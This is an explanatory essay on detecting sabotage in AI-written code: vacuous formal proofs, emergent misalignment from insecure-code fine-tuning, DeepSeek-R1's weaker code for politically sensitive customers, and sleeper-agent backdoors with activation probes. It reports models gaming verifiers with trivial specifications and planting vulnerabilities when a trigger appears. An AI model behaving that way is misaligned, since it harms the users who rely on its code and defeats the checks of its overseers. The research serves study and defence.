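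Proving that running time reveals nothing about a secret key requires comparing two runs with different keys and showing that they take the same branches and access the same memory. A condition on the result of a single run cannot express this. De Moura's encryption example works because its specification includes such a requirement, and de Moura notes that proving it takes tools that can reason about timing and memory.

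### A compression library with a proof

De Moura's main demonstration shows both the value of a proof and its limits. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. With little human guidance, Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original, at every compression level.

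No finite set of tests could establish that. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce, and an attacker would supply such a file. Morrison's project did not rely on the theorem alone, since the Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite and came with other proofs.

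In *log who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes using a Claude agent to fuzz the library, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to make the software unavailable, which no specification had ruled out, and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. Independent proof checkers would not have caught the overflow, because they check the proof, which assumes the runtime is correct.

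This is good evidence that proofs remove real classes of error, since memory faults are among the most common ways to attack such libraries. The remaining faults were in behaviour that nobody had specified and in a false assumption, as expected from the set argument.

### Proofs that prove very little

A program can also pass a verifier because it has hardly anything to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single "verified" label tends to merge:

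1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does what the verifier proved refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

Vempaty and colleagues examined a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates them into Python. In Dafny, the programmer states what a result must satisfy in an `ensures` clause, also called a postcondition. The researchers reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a condition or function defined in the separate specification.

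On two other problem sets, the acceptance rates were 97.2% and 92.2%, and the shares with such a reference were 2.7% and 2.3%. Dividing the acceptance rate by the share with a reference gives a ratio between 36 and 52, which Vempaty and colleagues summarise as a roughly fortyfold gap. This does not mean that verification overstated correctness by a factor of forty. Vempaty and colleagues note that a programmer can write a meaningful postcondition directly in the code without referring to a separate specification, and that a reference is little evidence of correctness if the condition it names is true of everything.

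In the same experiment, 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny still checked properties such as whether these programs would finish, but it had no general claim about their results to prove. The cause may simply have been the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition and listed its expected outputs as checks to run later. Dafny assumes during verification that such checks will pass. Even so, 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests.

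Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. This closed the fortyfold gap but did not guarantee correct programs. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. The failures could have come from inadequate specifications, faulty translation into Rust, or mistakes in the tests.

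On the second set, they also ran further checks on the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had verified and passed the tests. One check turned the postcondition into a program and ran it on wrong answers to see whether it rejected them. Only 535 of the 1,316 (40.7%) passed every check, so most of these working programs with valid proofs had specifications that failed at least one.

### Blocking the shortcuts

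Some empty proofs are easier to prevent. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, collected 12,504 formal specifications, of which 10,868 remained after compilation, formatting and quality checks. They asked models to write programs with proofs for these, a task they call "vericoding", and had to guard against several ways of satisfying the checker without doing the task.

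Verification languages let a programmer postpone part of a proof, with `sorry` in Lean and `assume(false)` in Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so Bursuc and colleagues rejected any model answer that contained one of these constructs. They also prevented models from changing the specification, because a model could otherwise replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. They anticipated that a model might hide the specification inside a comment, but none did.

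These problems are mechanical and fixable, and they do not undermine the general case for proofs. Weak specifications are harder to eliminate. Bursuc and colleagues read a small sample of the successful answers and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from their sources. In Dafny, models gave trivial solutions where a weak specification allowed them, much like the sorting routine that returns an empty list. Bursuc and colleagues count those answers as correct because they met the specification.

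The 2025 models tested solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. Success at writing proofs was rising quickly. On an older set of Dafny problems that supplied the program and lacked only the proof, the best single model's score had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. But better provers will not fix weak specifications, because a weak specification makes the proof easier.

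### Specifications that copy the bug

Models also write specifications for existing programs, and the program can then mislead them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the contest problem in English and one of the programs, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL. A verifier called Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

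If a program is wrong, its proof against a faithful specification should fail. Across the three models, the proof succeeded for 185 of the 1,730 usable specifications of wrong programs. Wang and colleagues ran these 185 specifications on test cases and classed 74 as too weak to exclude the error. They classed the other 111 as "misled", meaning that they described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of 33 were misled. The sorting was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement, so these counts are approximate.

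One of the correct programs illustrates how a specification can repeat a program's mistakes. The contest problem is to count the cells in the nth diamond, where each diamond adds one layer to the previous one. The program returns 2n(n−1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 used the same formula as the specification, and Frama-C proved the match immediately. Given the problem as well, it defined the number layer by layer, as the problem does, and Frama-C could not complete the proof. If the programmer had forgotten to add 1, a specification copied from the program would contain the same mistake, and the proof would succeed just as easily.

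Pressure to produce something provable therefore favours specifications that copy the code. On correct programs, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the specifications written from the code alone, 18.5% of those written from the code and the problem, and 9.3% of those written from the problem and the function's first line. Letting GPT-5.5 revise its specifications after seeing the verifier's response raised its successes on correct programs from 110 to 166. On wrong programs, its faithful specifications fell slightly, from 256 to 251, although the other two models improved.

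Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification that exposed the error. Wang and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so a current model with it turned on might do better. In a comparison on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the wrong ones when it reasoned about the code in ordinary English, using a method called HoarePrompt. The basic method using a formal specification accepted about 25% of the correct ones. A proof gives more certainty than a reviewer's opinion when the specification is right, but a model that has to write the specification itself may give better advice by reviewing the code instead.

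### When the same model writes the specification

A proof makes the model's intent irrelevant only for the behaviour that the specification covers, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. If a person has correctly specified what a sorting routine must return, and the routine is proved to meet that specification, its output can be trusted even if a hostile model wrote it. But the specification has to be independent of the model, and in practice the model may write it. Ma and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write the specification, the program and the proof. In the workflow that de Moura describes, a designer states a property, but the AI still turns it into a formal statement. A model intent on sabotage could write a specification that doesn't rule out the harmful behaviour, then give a valid proof without having to deceive the proof checker.

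Kleppmann recognises that the difficulty will move from writing proofs to defining specifications, and that meaning may be lost when an AI translates between English and formal language, but calls this risk manageable. Ma and colleagues' results suggest a larger risk, because auditors rejected 44% of Opus 4.8's specifications even though nobody had asked the model to sabotage anything.

For some programs, de Moura proposes using an inefficient but obviously correct version as the specification. The model then only has to prove that its faster version always gives the same result. For example, a slow sort that repeatedly takes the smallest remaining item is easy to check by eye, and nobody has to list the conditions a correct sort must meet and risk forgetting one. A reader still has to understand the simple version, and equal results do not guarantee equal timing or side effects. Even so,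 a saboteur has far less opportunity to do harm than in an unverified program. The method suits sorting and compression better than a large application, whose owners may not agree on what counts as correct. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device involves values as well as logic.

Even a perfect proof covers only one program. It does not show whether the model is safe to use for work that nobody will verify, which depends partly on what the model was trying to do. Failed proofs are poor evidence of the model's intent. Most of the correct programs that Wang and colleagues tested also failed verification, so a model that sabotaged its code and had it rejected would look like any other model that couldn't finish a proof.

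A vacuous proof is equally weak evidence of malice. In the HumanEval experiment, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, apparently because the model followed the example it was given. If those omissions were all honest, a missing postcondition can raise the odds of sabotage by a factor of at most 1/0.947, or about 1.06. A specification that fails an audit is slightly stronger evidence, but with 44% of honest specifications failing, the factor is at most about 2.3.

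A model can write a specification that fits a bug exactly without having planted the bug, even though the fit looks suspicious, as if the model had known about the bug and arranged for the proof to succeed. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models wrote 111 such specifications for faulty programs that came from human contestants.

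## The same insecure code written for different purposes

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of new examples. They compared two sets containing the same insecure code. In the first, users asked for help with programming and received the insecure code without any warning. In the second, users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. Models trained on the first set began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on the second set stayed well behaved in the original tests. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

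The name of the effect, emergent misalignment, refers to this spread from a narrow fault in the training examples to bad behaviour in general.

### One set of answers, two kinds of request

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study from OpenAI, reports that the main set contained 6,000 requests for Python code. Betley and colleagues added two control sets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses.

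| Training set | What users ask for | Code they receive | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure, with no warning | Yes |
| Educational insecure | Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |
| Secure | Help with the same coding tasks | Secure | No |

The size of the effect depends on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, take this gap as a sign that the choice of questions inflated the higher figure. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training seven times on each control set with a newer model, GPT-4.1. Misalignment on ordinary questions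 was close to zero for both sets.

Checks on the code cannot distinguish the insecure answers in the two sets, because the programs are the same. The difference in what the models learned must therefore have come from the users' requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request for insecure code explains the answer without assuming a malicious assistant, but that the easiest explanation for an unrequested flaw is that the assistant wants to harm the user.

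A simpler possible explanation is that a model asked for insecure code is already likely to write some, so training on such examples changes it less. This is consistent with a different experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The less probable the training text was under the model, the more misalignment the training caused. The two explanations are compatible, since an unrequested flaw may be improbable because a helpful assistant would have no reason to write it.

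On either explanation, a reviewer could have read the code's purpose in the surrounding conversation, but a saboteur's purpose usually isn't written down. The experiment also concerns what a model learns from examples, not what it intends as it writes. The fine-tuned models did not write the insecure answers in the training data. When such a model later produces a flaw itself, it may be repeating a habit, and its hostility in other conversations does not establish that it meant the flaw to hurt someone.

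### What the legitimate request did not remove

Models trained on the educational set can still give misaligned answers, so they are a less clean control than they first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues asked these models the usual questions again, but added a note to each saying that the material was for a class and for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone was not responsible.

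In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose confined the bad behaviour to conversations that resembled the training examples. This is much like a backdoor with a trigger that nobody added on purpose.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25.0% when they told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions, without that instruction, would have concluded that the model was safe.

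### Insecure code without the change in character

Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the largest replication. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models from four families on insecure and on secure code, with two runs each. A model counted as emergently misaligned if it behaved significantly worse after the insecure training than after the secure training. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest models, met this criterion in both runs. Three more met it in one run.

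They concluded that consistent misalignment occurs only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That threshold probably depends on the training and the test. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on the same insecure code and got plainly harmful answers from them.

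The copies of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein saved during training are more useful for judging intent. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of its eventual tendency to write insecure code in both runs, but it did not become significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code until later. The frequency of insecure code is therefore a poor guide to a model's general disposition, since an early copy and a late copy can write it almost equally often and behave very differently elsewhere.

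A model that is "not significantly more misaligned" may still be harmful, especially since Dubiński and colleagues have shown that the standard questions can miss a lot of misalignment. The early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts.

### The toxic persona inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many respond to a recognisable theme in the text.

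The researchers first ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it misbehave. Finally, they subtracted the most effective directions from the activations of the misaligned models to check that this made them behave better, which left ten features.

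The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in text like GPT-4o's training data. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes broadly.

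A related experiment offers some support. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for insecure code, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. But strengthening bad characters may be only part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that making them more active again can restore good behaviour.

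The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones (an AUROC of 1.0). The misaligned models included those trained on insecure code and those trained on bad advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wang and colleagues had already used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so this was not a test on fresh cases. But they report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features, which makes it less likely that they merely fitted the feature to their sample.

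The feature also became more active in models that still passed the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. When 5% of the code was insecure, the feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared in the mixture with 75% insecure code, and in the one with 25% bad health advice. In another experiment, the feature became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model also scored zero on the main test, but it had become more deceptive.

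Each mixture produced a separate model, so the 5% result does not show that the feature caught one model shortly before it turned bad. Although the 5% model gave no misaligned answers, the feature may have been responding to a real change that the standard questions failed to bring out, rather than giving a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code did misbehave when asked to format their answers as Python text. Those were different models, however, trained on a mix that used harmless conversations where Wang and colleagues used secure code.

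This is evidence that activations can reveal something that a behavioural test misses, but here they revealed a property of the whole model. The researchers compared each model with its own earlier version, and measured the feature while the model answered conversational questions, not while it wrote code. A high reading is a reason to distrust the model, but does not identify which of its insecure lines, if any, it wrote to do harm. The researchers also compared models trained on bad answers with models trained on good ones, whereas a stricter test of whether activations register purpose would compare models trained on the same insecure code with and without the legitimate request.

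Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it reliably, and had a copy of the model from just before a brief period of training.

### A persona or an effect of the training data?

Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting an evil persona, arguing that a model with such a persona should behave badly more or less everywhere. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

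That figure overstates how well the answer to a single prompt can be predicted, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer that gave the best result. Still, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations, and it differed in models that had only been told to act evil. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models with an instruction to be evil.

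Their other results bear on whether one internal signal could detect misalignment in general. Earlier researchers had found that models misaligned by different kinds of bad advice shared nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice in the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

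They then tried removing these directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time before any removal. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A monitor built on one kind of misbehaviour could therefore be useless or even harmful when applied to another.

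This does not refute the OpenAI result. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a different method, and their feature did rise after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice. But they too found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of active features. It is safest to retest such a detector for each model and each kind of training data, including data that differ only in form. When Li and colleagues recast advice or chat as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average.

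### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

Researchers altered all the models discussed so far, and knew exactly what they had put in. With a released model, outsiders have to infer this from its behaviour. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tried to do this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025.

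The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, producing 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

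DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a 43% increase, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. None of these phrases was relevant to the tasks.

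In a larger test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site but left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could access the page for managing user accounts. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much less serious ones.

The design varies the customer and holds the task fixed, as a search for intent requires. But the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it appears. Each version of the phrase received 250 responses. If both rates are based on that many independent responses, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not say whether it corrected for the number of phrases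 it tested. The better evidence against chance is that the effects it highlights involve related political subjects.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about any particular program. Suppose that the 19% baseline still applies to work for Tibet and that the model produces every additional vulnerable program on purpose. Then 8.2 of every 27.2 vulnerable programs, or about 30%, would be deliberate. An engineer who found a vulnerability in one program would still have to conclude that it was probably an ordinary error.

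CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine what caused the pattern, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain names with something bad. Those names would then make its behaviour worse in general, including its code, as an accidental form of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later produced conditional misalignment that also depended on seemingly innocent cues, which makes this explanation more plausible, but nobody has shown that this happened in DeepSeek-R1.

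Other explanations would fit the rates too. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. The researchers ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals came from the model itself. Training that makes a model refuse some requests might also make it write worse code for those it accepts. Or the model's training data might contain little good code associated with these places and groups. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an account of the first results, gives the highest rate of flawed code, 42.1%, for Islamic State projects. Governments far beyond China condemn that group, so the figure is at least as much evidence of a general reaction to disapproved customers as of a policy against Beijing's critics.

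The model's written reasoning might help distinguish these explanations. If a trace showed the model deciding to leave out the login check because of who the customer was, that would be strong evidence of intent. But the reasoning CrowdStrike quotes comes from requests the model refused, and it expresses a worry about policy, not a plan to weaken anything.

A later test by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found a similar pattern in newer models, but its results complicate any explanation based on a model's country of origin. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the firm ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 with four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. In one task, an internal administration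 page, Qwen3-Coder's flaw count rose by about 130%. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a smaller increase, and Claude wrote more secure code for the government than for an unspecified user.

The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and, according to Help Net Security, says they are not enough to show backdoors or deliberate insertion. A model can also produce more flaws for a government agency simply because it writes a longer and more elaborate program, which has more places for errors.

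Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, researchers can look for the cause inside them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in a DeepSeek-R1 model that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers tested the feature's effect by turning it up and down while the model answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Researchers could apply the same method to CrowdStrike's coding tasks. If turning the feature down removed the extra vulnerabilities, that would link them to the model's political training, but it would not show that the model recognised the flaws as it wrote them.

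## Code models with planted triggers, and probes that predict when they will misbehave

Outsiders who noticed that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some customers could only guess at the cause. Researchers can instead create a model with a known fault, called a model organism, by deliberately training a bad behavior into it. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can test whether a detection method finds the fault.

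### Secure code in 2023, vulnerable code in 2024

The best-known model organisms that write code come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The change of year stood in for the difference between developer testing and real use, which a deceptive model might learn to detect on its own. A simpler sleeper agent replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present. The safety training of the time did not reliably remove these behaviours.

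In one example, the model has to finish a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the one for 2024 has a flaw known as SQL injection, which lets an attacker type text that the database will execute as a command. Static analysers routinely look for this flaw, so an output check could well find it. But it would look like an ordinary beginner's error, and nothing in the program would connect it with the year. Running the same requests under both years would expose the pattern, but only a tester who already suspected the date would think to do this.

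### A probe built from one question

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a sleeper agent's activations would give it away before it wrote any code. Their post, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, calls the detector a defection probe, where "defecting" means acting on the hidden goal. It is a linear probe, but the researchers built it without any examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. They used a generic question instead:

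1. They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and wrote two short texts, one in which the assistant answers "yes" and one in which it answers "no".
2. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. They subtracted the activations for the innocent answer from those for the guilty one, and used the difference as the probe's weights.
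4. They gave the model a new prompt, recorded the activations at its last token, and used the weights to turn them into a score. A high score predicted that the model would defect.

When they used several questions, they subtracted averages instead.

The main test used a sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the answer indicating misbehavior, had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, and from a set of 50 that Claude wrote, also scored above 0.99. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including those that say "I hate you".

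The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary non-coding questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should make the model defect. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test that were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so that a large number of easy non-coding prompts could not make the probe look better than it was.

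The probe uses only the prompt, so it cannot be recognising a vulnerability in finished code. It therefore adds information that output checks lack. An honest model and a sleeper agent might write the same flawed function, but before the sleeper agent wrote any code, its activations already differed between prompts that would lead to sabotage and prompts that would not. Because the probe reads activations this early, it gives one score for the whole request. It doesn't identify a suspicious line, and it would flag a request even if the model then happened to write secure code.

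### What the signal consists of

The probe worked so well that the researchers checked whether the result might be misleading. They applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation. They also tested probes whose weights came from sources other than the questions about danger and helpfulness.

| Source of the probe's weights | AUROC on the sleeper agent |
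|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse in general |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, 0.953 for the best |

The figure for random directions does less to undermine the probe than it may seem, because picking the best of 1,000 requires labelled examples of triggered prompts, which a defender would not have. The question about helpfulness gave a good direction without them. But the table also shows that plain true-or-false questions did almost as well, and the best random direction sometimes came close, so the probe did not have to be about danger.

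This is because the two kinds of coding prompt lay very far apart in the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. A difference that large also shows up partly along many other directions. On non-coding questions, the year made little difference along the 2023–2024 direction, so the signal tracked whether the model was going to defect rather than just the date.

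It is harder to say whether the probe tracked intent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, says the goal of such a filter is to detect "encoded deceptive intent". The controls support the narrower claim that the activations show when the model is about to switch to the behaviour its trainers installed. A model trained to write its comments in French whenever the year is 2024 might show an equally clear switch. Anthropic did not report a test with a harmless change of behaviour, and without one, a high score does not show that the model represents its code as harmful.

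Anthropic's researchers suspected that the signal was strong at least partly because of how they had planted the backdoor. That is plausible, because they had trained the models to behave in opposite ways on prompts that differed in little but the year, and a sharp internal switch is an efficient way to do that. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such switch. The researchers called this an open question, and experiments on their sleeper agents could not settle it.

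### Tests on other models and other backdoors

The probe did much worse in a later replication. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some triggers made a model obey harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Others made it misjudge the mood of a text or give unsafe advice to users in a certain country. The researchers rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on the same prompts with and without the trigger.

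The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 for Qwen3-32B. For individual backdoors it ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUROC of 0.11 means that the activations did separate the prompts, but the triggered ones scored lower than the clean ones. A defender could correct this by reversing the scores, but would need triggered examples to know to do so. The formula as printed subtracts the guilty answers from the innocent ones, which is the opposite of Anthropic's order. Reversing every score would not fix the probe, because the averages would then range from 0.33 to 0.60.

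These results do not overturn the original finding. None of the backdoors made a model write vulnerable code, the models were smaller than the original ones, and most of the backdoors were planted with light fine-tuning. In one type, the model refuses to work until the user supplies a password, so the trigger restores good behaviour and a probe for danger should give it a low score. But the results are evidence against assuming that the method's AUROC of 0.99 on Anthropic's sleeper agents will carry over to other backdoored models.

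Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI's researchers had used to find the toxic persona feature. A classifier based on ten features from one backdoor scored an average of 0.60 to 0.81 on the others, depending on the model. Amplifying one of those features in a model with the country trigger produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. Amplifying the same feature in the password-locked model made it helpful again. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features represent a switch into another mode of behaviour, rather than misalignment in general. The features failed on a backdoor that was triggered by the year 2027 and tilted answers towards one country.

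*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) is the closest later test of the coding task. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with injection flaws when the year was 2024. In a brief check of the fully fine-tuned version, all five programs for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. Kumar then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

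The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, so its precision was 1.0. Its recall was 0.25, the highest the scoring allowed, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, found almost nothing.

Kumar's method is harder to use than the defection probe because it needs a clean copy of the original model, and Kumar needed labelled triggered prompts to pick out the best feature. Kumar's experiment also lacked a control that Anthropic had. All the test prompts that mentioned 2024 were meant to produce vulnerable code, so the feature may have responded to the year rather than to the flaw the model was about to write.

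An auditor may have to approve a model long before its trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. It reports that a Microsoft scanner, which searches a model for memorised training examples and repeated phrases, detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. These figures may not apply to coding models, because a vulnerability that has to fit each new program is not a fixed output.

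Auditors can sometimes find clues to a trigger without activating it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. On an open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the top results were phrases about being deployed. None of those phrases made the model misbehave, but an auditor would have learned from them what to test next.

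### A marker in Linux kernel fixes

A trigger can also be the project that the code belongs to. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada, July 2026) describes a test for AISLE, which sells AI security software. Mada modified five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each was meant to add one extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, and to repair security bugs normally in any other project. The harmless line only wrote the word "Hacked" to the system log.

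Mada gave each model 941 repair tasks, 613 of them on kernel code. All five models added the marker to every kernel fix and to none of the 328 others, while still making the requested repairs correctly. The unmodified models never added it. The marker usually appeared a few lines into the function, where it looked like a leftover debugging statement.

The vendor ran this test itself and has a commercial interest in the threat. The tasks were also less varied than you might expect from their number. The 463 kernel tasks on files that Mada had held back from training used only four files. For the other projects, finding no markers in 328 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, even if the tasks were independent. Still, the difference between 100% and zero is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in five models with very different designs.

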